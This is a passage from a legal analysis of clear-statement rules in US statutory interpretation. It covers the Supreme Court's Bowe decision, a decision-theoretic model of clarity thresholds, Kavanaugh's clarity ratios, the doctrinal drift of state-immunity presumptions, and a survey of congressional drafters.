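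She then read the cross-reference narrowly, as covering only how a panel of an appeals court certifies a motion. She compared the ban to an orange among apples, because the Supreme Court is not such a panel and a prisoner asks for its review only after the panel has finished.

The government argued that it would be odd for Congress to borrow four rules from a list and leave out the fifth. Sotomayor answered that Congress could easily have cited the numbered paragraph containing all five. The government also pointed out that the fifth rule partly concerns panels, since it bans rehearing. Sotomayor replied that even if federal prisoners were subject to that half of the rule, using it to bring in the other half would take away the Court's jurisdiction by implication. The 30-day limit did not persuade her either, because Congress might have wanted panels to hurry while still allowing review in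 the rare case that deserved it. She also did not find it strange to treat state and federal prisoners differently, since the law does so in many places, largely out of respect for state courts.

After deciding that the Court could hear the case, Sotomayor ruled for Bowe on the ban on repeating old claims, because that ban covers applications "under section 2254", which only state prisoners file. The appeals court must now reconsider his request. Jackson joined the opinion and added that the ban on certiorari would not have applied anyway. In her view, the panel had used the wrong criteria and so had neither granted nor denied permission in the sense the law required.

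Gorsuch dissented, and Justices Thomas, Alito and Barrett joined him on jurisdiction. He called the fifth rule a "package deal" because it bans rehearing and certiorari together. Every appeals court that had considered the question had applied the rehearing ban to federal prisoners, and the majority did not say they were wrong. He argued that the majority was therefore deleting the words "or for a writ of certiorari" for federal prisoners only. He added that Sotomayor herself had assumed in 2024, in an earlier case of Bowe's, that the ban applied to Bowe.

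Gorsuch also asked where the majority's rule came from, "if not from thin air". He considered several possibilities:

- The Constitution could not be the source, because the Court had already upheld the 1996 law's limits on repeat challenges, and the majority did not claim that its reading avoided a constitutional problem.
- *Boechler v. Commissioner* (2022) requires Congress to speak clearly before a court treats a procedural requirement as a limit on its jurisdiction. Everyone agreed that the ban on certiorari was such a limit.
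- In *Castro*, the Court was objecting to a reading that would have let the government seek review but not the prisoner. The ban in *Bowe* applied to both sides.
- Older decisions refused to infer limits on the Court's jurisdiction from silence, but this law mentioned certiorari expressly.

He thought Congress had written clearly enough to satisfy the rule anyway. Sotomayor replied that the Court in *Castro* had separately objected to shutting out a class of prisoners without a clear indication that Congress intended it. She also cited *Boechler* and *Morrison* to show that the Court sometimes demands clarity even when the Constitution would allow what Congress wants to do.

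### Was the rule in *Bowe* new?

In *The Supreme Court Creates a New Clear-Statement Rule*, Yale law student Foster calls the Court's rule "newly minted" and finds the best support for it in the presumption that Congress does not repeal laws by implication. One statute gives the Supreme Court broad power to review appeals court decisions, so anyone claiming an exception should have to show it clearly. But Gorsuch's point that the ban on review was express, and that only its scope was in doubt, counts against this argument.

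Foster is more doubtful about the other sources. The principle of reading limits on judicial review narrowly often rests on constitutional concerns, so he wonders whether Sotomayor was practising a kind of "stealth constitutional avoidance". The rule in *Boechler* dates from about 2006, ten years after Congress wrote the provisions in *Bowe*, and *Castro* dates from 2003. Congress could not have had either in mind, which is the same kind of objection Brennan raised in *Dellmuth*.

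In *Bare court majority sides with federal inmate on questions of habeas procedure*, Cooke calls the majority's discussion of the rule "surprisingly abbreviated" for such an important question about Congress and the Court. Cooke expects limited effects because few other statutes take away the Court's power to review cases, and notes that Congress now knows it must do so clearly.

The rule does seem to be new, at least as a general requirement, though Sotomayor built it from existing decisions. As Foster says, being new doesn't make it wrong, because judges often extend a principle from several cases that are only roughly similar. The rule probably affected the result, since Sotomayor described her answer on repeated claims as the best reading of the text, but on jurisdiction she claimed only that the law was at most ambiguous. Foster thinks she could have defended her reading as the most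 natural one. If she had, the dissent would have had no new rule to attack.

### What the denial of magic words is worth

The table places these decisions, and two from earlier sections, on the four steps.

| Decision | Decisive words | Step | Clear enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lac du Flambeau* | "sovereign immunity is abrogated"; "other foreign or domestic government" | Names the immunity; covers tribes by a general phrase | Yes |
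| *Seminole Tribe* | "the State", repeatedly | Names the affected party | Yes |
| *Kirtz* | "any person", defined to include a government agency | Names the affected party through a definition | Yes |
| *Atascadero* | "any recipient of Federal assistance" | General phrase | No |
| *Cooper* | "actual damages" | General phrase for the disputed remedy | No |
| *Dellmuth* | "bring a civil action" | Inference from the states' role in the statute | No |
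| *Bowe* | "certified as provided in section 2244" | Inference from a cross-reference | No |

Courts have found statutes clear enough when they name the government, but not when the required statement has to be inferred. General phrases have sometimes been enough and sometimes not. In the cases where the text fell short, the other side had a narrower reading with some support in the words or in legal usage. In *Kirtz*, by contrast, the government's reading required ignoring a definition that mentioned government agencies.

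Agreement or disagreement among lower courts is a poor guide to whether the Court will find a text clear. Before *Kirtz*, three appeals courts had let consumers sue federal agencies and two had not, yet the justices unanimously found the text clear. Before *Bowe*, the appeals courts that had considered the fifth rule all agreed that federal prisoners could not seek rehearing, but five justices found it unclear whether the rest of the sentence applied to those prisoners.

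Suppose the Court went further and never accepted a general phrase, while still denying that it required magic words. For someone drafting a new law, this would be almost the same as a magic words rule. The council in the parks example would write "the director may sell park land" under either rule, because those words are short and certain to work.

If the Court had insisted on the word "immunity", the statutes in *Seminole Tribe*, *Kimel* and *Kirtz* would all have failed the clear-statement test, even though each named the government. The Court's refusal to require magic words therefore has some value for people who rely on existing laws like these.

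Requiring specific wording is much less useful when the legislature has tried to cover everything. Suppose the ordinance let the director "dispose of park land in any way whatever", and she swapped a corner of one park for a larger field next door. Those words ought to be enough under *Lac du Flambeau*, because nobody could sensibly read them to exclude a swap. A court that never accepted general phrases would make the council list sales, leases, gifts, swaps and mortgages one by one. If the council forgot swaps, the director would lose, just as she would under a magic words rule.

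## Putting numbers on "clear"

It is hard to tell whether "plain" demands more than "clear", or whether two judges who both say "clear" mean the same thing. Probabilities make the comparison easier. Suppose a judge considers all the admissible evidence and puts the probability that the disfavoured reading is right at p. A presumption is then a rule that the judge should adopt that reading only if p is at least a threshold t.

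Scholars first used this approach for trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces it to papers by Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969), who used decision theory to model standards of proof. Critics have objected to putting probabilities on legal questions since at least 1971.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

In the parks case, the judge could make either of two mistakes. She could uphold a sale that the ordinance did not allow, or undo one that it did. Let a be the cost of wrongly adopting the disfavoured reading and b the cost of wrongly rejecting it. If she adopts the reading, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)a. If she rejects it, the expected cost is pb. She should therefore adopt it when

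(1 − p)a ≤ pb, which is the same as p ≥ a / (a + b).

So the threshold is t = a / (a + b). If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5 and she picks the more likely reading. If wrongly losing a park is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking a sale, t is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. Suppose she puts p at 0.8. Upholding the sale has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and undoing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she should undo the sale even though she thinks it was probably lawful.

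Only the ratio of the costs matters. If the park is ten times as valuable and this makes both mistakes ten times worse, the threshold stays where it was. High stakes raise it only when they fall mainly on one side. (The formula also assumes that the judge has to decide now; a reader who can ask what the words meant has a third option.)

| Threshold | How many times worse it is to adopt the reading wrongly than to reject it wrongly |
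|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.65 | About 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The cost ratio rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1. A judge who requires 0.99 has a cost ratio eleven times as high as one who requires 0.90, though she may sound only a little stricter.

People can easily confuse this ratio with the number of mistakes a court will make. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) illustrates the problem with a medical analogy. A doctor deciding when to operate should consider how likely the illness is, how much surgery helps people who have it and how much it harms people who don't. It would be absurd to decide instead by declaring that ten sick patients should go untreated before one healthy patient has surgery.

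Likewise, a threshold of 0.9 doesn't produce nine wrongful rejections for every wrongful adoption. If a court hears a hundred cases in which p is 0.95, it adopts the disfavoured reading every time and makes about five mistakes, all of them wrongful adoptions. If p is 0.85 in all hundred, it rejects the reading every time and is wrong about 85 times. A clear statement rule can therefore give the wrong answer in most of the cases it decides and still be justified, provided a wrongful adoption is nine times worse than a wrongful rejection.

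### Two ways to disfavour a reading

A linguistic canon is evidence of meaning, so it changes p. A substantive canon, in Eidelson and Stephenson's sense, has some effect that does not depend on its value as evidence, and it is natural to treat that effect as a change in t.

This helps with the dispute about whether demanding clarity on state immunity is just normal reading. Scalia suggested that Congress so rarely removes this immunity that readers should not expect it, which is a claim about p. Suppose a statute's words are four times as likely to appear if Congress meant to let people sue the states as if it did not. A judge who starts at even odds would put p at 0.8. But if only one in five statutes of this kind lets people sue states, the odds start at one to four, and the same words bring p only to 0.5.

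A judge who takes Scalia's view and uses a threshold of 0.5 will decide every case the same way as a judge who starts at even odds and uses a threshold of 0.8. Both need words that are at least four times as likely on the disfavoured reading as on the other. We can't tell from their decisions alone whether they think Congress rarely intends the disfavoured reading or think mistakes about it are serious. A judge who applies both adjustments needs words that are at least sixteen times as likely. That may be right if she has a separate reason for each adjustment, but otherwise she is counting one reason twice.

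### *Dellmuth* in numbers

Suppose the text of a statute gives the disfavoured reading a probability of 0.70, and the text and legislative history together give it 0.90. If t is 0.85, the reading passes when the judge may use the history and fails when she may not. It passes either way if t is 0.65 and fails either way if t is 0.95.

These invented numbers fit *Dellmuth v. Muth* reasonably well. Justice Kennedy accepted that the education statute supported an inference that families could sue states, and the legislative history strengthened that inference. With t at 0.85, Russell Muth wins under the appeals court's approach, which used the history, but loses under Kennedy's, which excluded it.

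But Kennedy also wrote that "imperfect confidence will not suffice". If he meant about 0.95, Muth would have lost even with the history. Taken literally, the phrase means that t is 1, which the formula gives only if b is zero, meaning that turning away a family whom Congress meant to let sue does no harm. The Court probably didn't apply such a standard, since on the same day five justices found an environmental statute clear enough even though four colleagues disagreed.

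The formula can also show what a court gives up by excluding evidence. Suppose a wrongful adoption does 17 units of harm and a wrongful rejection does 3, so that t is 0.85. If the text alone gives the reading a probability of 0.70, the judge rejects it, with an expected harm of 0.70 × 3 = 2.1. Now suppose she may read the committee report, which has a 60% chance of raising her probability to 0.90 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.40. (These figures must average 0.70, because she can't expect in advance that the report will move her in a particular direction.) If the probability rises, she adopts the reading, with an expected harm of 1.7. If it falls, she rejects the reading, with an expected harm of 1.2. The weighted average is 1.5, which is 0.6 less than without the report.

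Anyone who wants to exclude the report therefore needs a reason that outweighs this saving. Committee reports might be misleading or expensive to research, or it might be wrong in principle to let unenacted words decide a case.

The law professor Ryan Doerfler draws a similar distinction in *How Clear is "Clear"?* (2023). Evidence rules, as he calls them, govern how a court searches for meaning, for example by requiring judges to start with the text and look at other sources only if they have to. Decision rules determine what a court does if it is still unsure after the search. Doerfler thinks that evidence rules of this kind make the search worse except in unusual circumstances. For a decision rule, he asks whether one mistake is worse than the other, and by how much. He also argues that courts should nearly always apply the evidence rules first, because a judge can't know how much uncertainty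 is left until she has finished looking.

William Baude and Doerfler had raised a related puzzle in *The (Not So) Plain Meaning Rule* (2017). If legislative history is informative enough to help when a text is unclear, it is odd to treat it as worthless when the text is plain. They also noticed that "plain meaning" sometimes refers to the ordinary meaning of the words and sometimes to an obvious meaning, though a statute's ordinary meaning may not be obvious.

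The formula leaves out specificity, so it cannot explain *Atascadero*. A judge in that case could have been 95% sure that Scanlon's reading was right and still have had to rule for California.

### Kavanaugh's ratios

Judges hardly ever give numbers in their opinions, but Justice Kavanaugh did in speeches when he was a federal appeals judge. He had written in *Fixing Statutory Interpretation*, a 2016 review of a book by Judge Robert Katzmann, that judges have "wildly different conceptions" of whether a statute is clear (quoted in Josh Blackman's blog post *Kavanaugh*, 2016). As a result, they can agree on the best reading and still reach different results.

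One of his examples was a dispute over the phrase "established by the State" in the health insurance law known as Obamacare. On his own court, Judges Griffith and Randolph thought the phrase was unambiguous, and Judge Edwards did not.

In a 2017 lecture, published as *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers* (2018), Kavanaugh estimated that he applied "something approaching a 65/35 or 60/40 rule". If a text favoured one reading by that much, he called it clear and did not apply the canons that depend on ambiguity. He thought a few colleagues used something more like 90/10, at least in some cases. The case law did not establish which threshold was correct.

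The table shows what Kavanaugh's ratio would imply about how bad each kind of mistake is, though he did not base the ratio on that. At 65/35, wrongly calling a text clear is a little less than twice as bad as wrongly calling it ambiguous. At 90/10, it is nine times as bad. Judges on the same court probably don't disagree that much about how bad the mistakes are. More likely they have different habits, or the same judge's ratio changes with the kind of case.

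The difference mattered a great deal when courts still had to defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes. In *Two Challenges for the Judge as Umpire* (2017), Kavanaugh described a panel of three judges who all think a challenger has the better reading of a statute. Suppose each is 75% confident of that. One judge uses a 65/35 rule, calls the statute clear, and votes against the agency. The other two use a 90/10 rule, so they call it ambiguous and defer. The agency wins even though nobody on the panel thinks it has the better reading.

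Kavanaugh added that even if judges could agree on 80/20, they could not reliably tell whether a particular text was 80% clear. He therefore wanted them to stop using ambiguity as a trigger and look for the best reading. In a 2023 keynote address, he repeated his view from *Wooden* that the traditional tools nearly always produce an answer. The Supreme Court accepted much of this in agency cases the following year, when it abandoned deference in *Loper Bright*.

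His proposal would not eliminate the two problems he described, because he would keep plain statement rules, such as the presumptions against applying statutes abroad and against dispensing with a guilty state of mind. A court applying one of those rules would still have to decide how plain a statement must be.

Looking for the best reading also amounts to using a threshold, 0.5 in every case, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. Doerfler (2021), in *Late-Stage Textualism*, argues that textualist judges once held back, at least sometimes, when the law was unclear, but have more recently written as if each statute had only one plausible reading. A judge who is 55% sure can then write the same opinion as one who is 95% sure, so readers can't tell how confident the judge was.

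### Clear enough for what?

Doerfler is less troubled than Kavanaugh that judges have no single standard of clarity. He argues that calling a text "clear" means it is clear enough for present purposes, and purposes vary from one legal rule to another. People use the word this way all the time. Someone who glances at a bus timetable may say it is clear that the last bus leaves at eleven. If missing the bus would mean missing a flight, she might look at the same timetable and say she had better check, because a mistake would have worse consequences.

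On this view the stakes should affect how much clarity a court demands, as the formula also implies when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Kavanaugh complained that the survival of Obamacare's individual mandate in 2012 depended on whether the word "penalty" was ambiguous enough to include a tax. Chief Justice Roberts thought it was, and four dissenters disagreed. Someone who thinks that wrongly striking down a major law is much worse than wrongly stretching a word could defend Roberts for requiring more certainty before rejecting the reading that saved it. But the dissenters might have thought it just as bad to let Congress escape a constitutional limit, in which case a threshold near 0.5 would have been appropriate however important the case was.

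Doerfler also responds to the worry that clarity rules let judges decide cases by their own preferences. He says a judge can exaggerate by calling a fairly likely reading "clear", but she can just as easily call a fairly unlikely reading "more likely than not". He is right that no threshold prevents this. But everyone knows that "more likely than not" means above 50%, whereas "clear" could mean 65% or 90%. A judge who can choose between those thresholds without telling anyone has another way to get the result she wants, without misdescribing the text.

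The law professor Richard Re agrees that the standard should depend on the purpose of the rule. In *Clarity Doctrines* (2019), he lists several ways of setting it. A court could try to minimise the total number of mistakes, which in the formula means treating a and b as equal. It could also try to avoid disasters or protect vulnerable groups, giving some mistakes more weight in either case. Or it could stop once further research was no longer worthwhile. Re insists that choosing among these is a value judgment, which a court cannot settle with information about language.

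### Likely or obvious?

One objection to the formula is that clarity may depend more on how obvious a reading is than on how likely it is. A mathematician may be certain of the answer to a puzzle that most people could not solve. Re uses this example to separate certainty, which is the court's own confidence in an answer, from predictability, which is how far other readers would converge on it. An answer can also be predictable without being certain. People who hear a garbled message about where to meet might all guess that it said the clock at Grand Central Station, and all be wrong.

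The Supreme Court divided over this distinction in *Terry Williams v. Taylor* (2000). A federal statute lets prisoners challenge state convictions if a state court unreasonably applied "clearly established" federal law. Justice Stevens thought a decision that looked fine at first could be unreasonable if thorough analysis firmly convinced the federal court that it was wrong. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, asked whether the state court's application of existing precedent was objectively unreasonable. In later cases the Court required an error "beyond any possibility for fairminded disagreement". If a judge were 95% sure of a mistake after a month of work, that might meet Stevens's test but not the later one.

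The formula can accommodate this if, for a rule meant to give people notice, p is the probability that the people who need notice would have understood the statute that way when they had to act. This version fits *Pennhurst* well, because the Court asked whether states could have known what conditions came with federal money. *Dellmuth* is harder to place. Kennedy described the test as a search for what Congress intended, which suggests a concern with certainty, but a rule about whether state officials can find their obligations in the text is mostly about predictability.

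Re warns that a test of certainty can turn into the ordinary question of who is right, because judges tend to think that their own views are clearly correct. He also warns that a test of predictability can become stricter until judges demand a case or statute exactly on point. The rule on state immunity developed in a similar way before *Atascadero*, although the Court did not describe it in these terms.

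### Testing nearly a thousand law students

The best-known experiment on this question suggests that the choice between these approaches affects how biased the answers are. In *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about the meaning of statutes. They wanted to know whether students' policy views affected their judgments of ambiguity, and whether it mattered how the question was asked.

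When the researchers asked students whether they themselves found a statute ambiguous, the students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers. The researchers did not find this bias when they asked whether ordinary readers of English would agree about what the statute meant. Kavanaugh relied on the study's warning that judgments of ambiguity are dangerous because strong policy preferences easily bias them, but he didn't mention in either lecture that asking a different question seemed to help.

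The result is a good reason to have judges think about other readers, at least where a rule is supposed to give notice. But an unbiased answer can still be inaccurate, and the students may have been poor at predicting how ordinary people read statutes. Judges also have more practice than students at separating what a law means from what they would like it to mean, though Samaha's experiment suggests they can't always ignore what they are supposed to.

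In *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text* (2024), Jonathan Choi used language-processing software to estimate how similar words are in meaning, and found that the text in real cases was often indeterminate. The estimates also varied substantially with the collection of writing he used, so anyone using the software still has to decide whose use of language counts.

Legal scholars still disagree about how to judge clarity. Walker (2026), in *Vagueness' Three Faces*, objects to the literal approach he finds in lenity and in the doctrine against vague laws. He thinks courts should generally judge clarity by a community's understanding, with room for individual circumstances when justice requires it. He uses federal Indian law as his model and compares his approach to the old division between ordinary legal rules and equity, which let courts depart from those rules to avoid unfairness.

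### Can anyone measure the probability of a meaning?

A more basic objection is that p may not exist in any useful sense. Doerfler quotes Judge Easterbrook: "There is no metric for clarity." A weather forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain can check how often it rains after such forecasts. A judge who is 70% sure of a statute's meaning usually has no later event to check against, and a higher court's decision shows only what other judges thought.

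Re considers three possible meanings of a figure like 80/20 and finds problems with each. It could be a score for the arguments on each side, but nobody knows how many points an argument is worth, and a narrow lead sometimes makes the answer clear. It could be the chance that a judge would keep her opinion if she had perfect information, but judges who know all the same facts can still disagree about which ones matter legally. Or it could be the share of qualified readers who would agree, but people often think a legal answer is clear because of the issue itself, whatever a poll would show. He concludes that percentages are misleading because they suggest a precision that legal judgment doesn't have and hide the interests a court is weighing.

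The third meaning is measurable in principle, since researchers could ask a hundred lawyers or members of the public to read a statute. For a rule about notice, the results would be close to what the court wants to know. For a rule that depends on the judge's own certainty, she often needs only a rough range. If she thinks p is between 0.6 and 0.8, she can reject the reading under a threshold of 0.9 without choosing a more exact figure. Imprecision is a serious problem only when the range includes the threshold. It also counts against very high thresholds, because a judge can't reliably tell 0.95 from 0.99, though they are very different standards in the table.

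The objection is harder to answer when there is no right answer about what a statute means. If the council never thought about selling parks and its words fit both readings equally well, more information won't bring p closer to 0 or 1, and neither decision would be a mistake about what the ordinance means. The judge could still compare the consequences of allowing and forbidding the sale, but she would be choosing a policy. If she reports that choice as a finding that the text was "unclear", she leaves out the part of her reasoning that decided the case.

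## What makes courts demand more clarity or less

Judges usually justify how much clarity they demand by saying that the Constitution protects the value at stake, that courts can't easily protect it in any other way, that the power someone claims is very large, or that a mistake would be hard to undo. They seldom justify it by weighing the harm of one mistake against the harm of another. Each of the four usual reasons explains only some of the Supreme Court's choices.

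### Constitutional values

According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, most judge-made clear statement rules protect values found in the Constitution. Examples include the rule on state immunity and a rule that Congress must be clear when limiting the President's freedom to dismiss executive officials.

If courts demand clarity because of the Constitution, they should demand less of it where the Constitution already gives an official some of the power. Justice Gorsuch accepts this in his concurrence in the Supreme Court's tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), and uses it to explain *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The Court held in *Hamdi* that these general words let the government detain enemy combatants, a large power that the law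 did not mention. In Gorsuch's view, general words were enough because detaining enemies is a traditional part of war and the Constitution makes the President commander-in-chief.

The strength of other presumptions matches their constitutional basis less closely. Nobody doubts that Congress may regulate conduct abroad, yet *Morrison* still required a clear indication that it had. Justice Gorsuch complains that colleagues who dislike the major questions doctrine have adopted rules with much weaker constitutional roots, citing *Bowe*. Lenity, by contrast, protects fair warning, which has a good claim to constitutional status, but Justice Kavanaugh would hardly ever let lenity decide a case.

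Judges also have to say which constitutional value is at stake, and they can do so loosely. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), a couple had begun filling their lot near an Idaho lake with dirt and rocks to build a house when the Environmental Protection Agency told them the lot contained protected wetlands. Justice Alito's majority opinion required "exceedingly clear language" before a statute could significantly change the balance between federal and state power, or the government's power over private property. McGarity, in *When Canons Can Corrupt*, treats the private property requirement as an emerging rule and calls the norms behind such rules mirages. He is a fierce critic of the current Court, but he has a point here. Although the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, it doesn't say that environmental statutes must be unusually clear.

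### Values that courts seldom enforce directly

The Congressional Research Service notes that courts can use a clear statement rule to reject a reading of a statute even when that reading would be constitutional. Justice Barrett asked in *Learning Resources* why judges should make it harder for Congress to delegate a power that the Constitution lets it delegate. The usual answer is that courts have trouble protecting some constitutional values any other way.

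The presumption against retroactive laws fits this explanation. Courts strike down laws that punish people for acts that were legal at the time. They rarely strike down retroactive civil laws, but they require Congress to make its intention clear, as in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). *Gregory* fits too, since it came six years after the Court stopped trying to define which state functions Congress couldn't regulate. After the Court upheld a federal ban on home-grown medical marijuana in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), some observers hoped it would now limit federal power by reading statutes narrowly. *A False Dawn for Federalism* (Somin, 2006) describes this hope and, as its title suggests, treats it as misplaced.

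Courts have not relaxed these presumptions since they went back to enforcing the limits on Congress directly, as they should have if the presumptions are substitutes for direct enforcement. The Court revived direct limits in the mid-1990s, but in *Kimel* (2000) it still required Congress to state clearly that it was removing the states' immunity. It found a clear statement, then held that Congress had no power to remove the immunity. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it used a federalism presumption to hold that an arsenic-based compound was not a "chemical weapon" under a broad statutory definition, though Justice Scalia thought it beyond doubt that the definition covered the chemicals. A defender of the substitute view could say that the revived limits still leave much of federalism unprotected, but would then need a way to tell how much protection is enough.

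### The size of the power

The idea that larger powers need clearer authority is much older than the major questions doctrine. During an investigation into seditious libel, the crime of stirring up hostility to the government, the English Secretary of State ordered his messengers to seize the papers of a writer named John Entick. Entick sued the messengers for trespass, and in *Entick v. Carrington* (1765) Lord Camden ruled that the seizure was unlawful. Gorsuch quotes two reports of the judgment. In one, the law behind such a power should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". In the other, the power "ought to be as clear as it is extensive".

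*Entick* is good evidence that the principle is old but offers little help in applying it. The government relied largely on its long practice of issuing such warrants, and Camden found no law that authorized them, so he didn't have to decide how clear a statute would need to be.

A sliding scale yields some predictions. In the parks example, "manage and improve" surely lets the director rent out a bandstand for an afternoon, and it probably lets her lease a café for five years. Words too unclear to let her sell one park are also too unclear to let her sell ten. But the scale can't settle whether she may sign a thirty-year lease. It also depends on the assumption that as a power grows, the harm from wrongly allowing it grows faster than the harm from wrongly blocking it. That is plausible for seizing a writer's papers, but less obvious in an emergency, when blocking a power that the legislature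 did give could be disastrous.

In recent cases, the Court seems to demand the same clarity once the stakes are high enough, rather than more clarity as they rise. In *Learning Resources*, the government had cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion. Chief Justice Roberts said these stakes dwarfed those of earlier cases about cancelling student loans ($430 billion) and a pandemic ban on evictions (nearly $50 billion). Yet he asked for "clear congressional authorization", the same thing the Court had required in the student loan case. On a sliding scale, the President would have needed something clearer. The Court's conclusion that a power to "regulate" importation does not include tariffs also applies as much to a one percent tariff on one product as to the 145 percent that most Chinese goods faced at one point.

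A clarity requirement that either applies or doesn't should be easier to use than one that varies by degree, but judges still have to agree on what triggers it. On one day in January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked a federal vaccination rule covering 84 million workers and allowed another covering about 10 million people in health care. Both rules rested on general language about health and safety. The majority in the health care case relied mainly on the government's long practice of setting conditions for hospitals that take federal money, rather than on the smaller number of people covered.

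Gorsuch and Kavanaugh even agreed, more or less, on four clues to whether the President's authority was clear:

- whether he was claiming a new power under an old statute
- how earlier administrations had read the statute
- whether the subject was within his expertise
- whether the statutory language was oblique

Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought all four factors favoured the President. Gorsuch thought three of them went the other way. He added that the list was not exhaustive and that satisfying one factor did not guarantee a result. Because two justices can use the same test and disagree about most of its factors, a lawyer advising an agency can't be very confident how a court will apply it, except in extreme cases.

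### How hard a mistake is to correct

Gorsuch also argues that Congress can't easily correct a court's mistake. If a private agent oversteps, the principal can prevent a repeat by withdrawing the agent's authority. But once a court reads a doubtful statute as giving the President a power, Congress needs a new law to take it back, and the President can veto that law. Gorsuch accepts that Congress might use its control over spending to bargain, but he doubts that any President would willingly give up a power like the one over tariffs.

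This is a good argument because the two mistakes are not equally hard to fix. If a court wrongly denies the President a power, he will usually be happy to sign a bill granting it. Wrongly finding the power does more harm because that mistake is likely to last longer.

Scalia seems to have made a similar argument from the other side in *Dellmuth*. In *Disability and the Ongoing Federalism Revolution*, Eyer and Tani reconstruct the justices' discussions from their private papers. According to Justice Blackmun's notes, Scalia told his colleagues to let Congress pass a statute if it wanted families to be able to sue states. Congress passed one the next year.

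But how easily Congress can correct a court's reading can't explain why the rule on state immunity is so strict. Presidents have no obvious personal stake in whether families can sue states, so Congress could probably have restored the immunity about as easily as it removed it. Eskridge and Frickey, criticizing clear statement rules, pointed out that the veto can also protect a narrow reading the President likes. McGarity thinks Congress is so unlikely to act after an agency loses in court that the loss is effectively permanent. And a President can veto a bill that takes back any power, minor or major, so Gorsuch still needs the size of the power to explain why only extraordinary claims require clear authority.

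When Congress passed the tariff statute in 1977, the two houses could end a national emergency by majority vote, without the President's signature. The Supreme Court held such arrangements unconstitutional in 1983, so the President can now veto an attempt to end an emergency. That veto is a good reason for judges to be careful today, but it is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1977, when it had reason to think it could take the power back fairly easily.

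### How a standard drifts

A presumption can become stronger or weaker while the value it protects stays the same. The rule on state immunity, for example, went through several versions in less than forty years.

| Year | Case | What was enough, or what the Court required |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | *Parden* | A general phrase, "every common carrier by railroad", covered a state railway |
| 1973 | *Employees* | A clear intention, which judges could look for in legislative history |
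| 1974 | *Edelman* | Express language or an overwhelming implication |
| 1985 | *Atascadero* | Unmistakably clear language in the statute itself |
| 1989 | *Dellmuth* | Evidence "both unequivocal and textual" |
| 2000 | *Kimel* | A definition naming states, in a second statute that the first one borrowed from |

The standard moved from the first row to the fifth over several decisions. Each opinion could quote the strictest phrase from the last one and add a little. In *Welch* (1987), about an injured Texas highway employee, the Court overruled *Parden* so far as it conflicted with the new demand for unmistakable language. Two years later, Justice Kennedy presented his sentence in *Dellmuth* as merely reaffirming *Atascadero*. But one of Blackmun's law clerks wrote that the battle over the "extreme plain statement requirement" had been lost.

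The language also spread to new subjects. The Court in *Gregory* took its requirement of unmistakable clarity from *Atascadero*, although immunity was not at issue in *Gregory*. Eyer and Tani point out that, read broadly, *Gregory* could apply wherever a federal law affects the states. Some lower courts have read it to cover only laws that affect a state's basic identity as a sovereign.

Eyer and Tani think the standard rose partly because so many of the cases were about disability. These attracted less attention than cases about race or sex, so justices who might have resisted were less alert. They contrast *Fitzpatrick v. Bitzer* (1976), a sex discrimination case in which the Court did not seem to apply a plain statement rule. They do not claim that the Court planned this, or that it could not have raised the standard without the disability cases. Their theory is plausible, but *Fitzpatrick*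 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress had amended the discrimination law in that case to name governments expressly, and the law might well have passed a strict test too.

### New standards for old statutes

Drift is a particular problem for statutes already on the books, as Justice Brennan complained in *Dellmuth*. His complaint is awkward for a Court that presumes against retroactive laws, since that presumption is meant partly to protect people who relied on the old rules.

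This problem is even worse for agency statutes. Before the Court abandoned deference to agencies in *Loper Bright*, Congress could leave a gap in a statute and expect the agency to fill it. Gorsuch describes that deference as nearly the opposite of the major questions doctrine. Today, if the question is important enough, the same gap counts against the agency. Gorsuch calls this a "return to form" because he finds that courts demanded clear authority from agencies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Barrett reads the Supreme Court cases he cites as ordinary attempts to work out what statutes meant. Even if Gorsuch is right, the earlier practice is little help to someone who drafted a statute in 1995, when courts deferred to agencies.

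Courts could solve this by applying the standard in force when Congress passed the statute. This would be fairer, but difficult with laws that Congress has amended many times, because neighbouring sections might need different standards. Some judges would also reject it in principle. They could say that if a presumption protects the Constitution, the protection shouldn't depend on whether an earlier Court had noticed the need for it.

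### What congressional drafters knew

All of this assumes that the people who write statutes pay attention to the courts' presumptions. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) tested that assumption by interviewing 137 congressional staff members in 2011 and 2012, with 171 questions in each interview. Nearly all the staff members were lawyers responsible for drafting. They came from 26 committees and from the nonpartisan offices that draft bills for each house, with Republicans and Democrats almost equally represented.

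About two-thirds of respondents said they knew of rules under which courts read an unclear statute in a particular way unless Congress clearly says otherwise. About 30% said they could name a clear statement rule that mattered in drafting. When asked for examples, only six people, or 4% of the sample, named a real one. Others named lenity or deference to agencies instead.

The staff knew more about ordinary federalism presumptions. About 80% recognized the name of at least one, and 65% of those said it played a role when they drafted. But they mostly treated the presumptions as a reminder to think about the states. When it is unclear whether federal law displaces state law, the presumption is supposed to lead courts to favour the states, but only 6% of the sample expected this, and twice as many expected the opposite.

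The sample of 137 out of roughly 650 committee and drafting-office lawyers was not random, and the volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject. If so, their colleagues probably knew even less. But someone can know that a bill must mention immunity without knowing that lawyers call this a clear statement rule. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 has a section headed "State immunity", so someone working on it had been following the Court's decisions. Drafters can also copy wording that worked last time without knowing why it worked. The interviews took place before most of the major questions cases, so they can't show what drafters know now.

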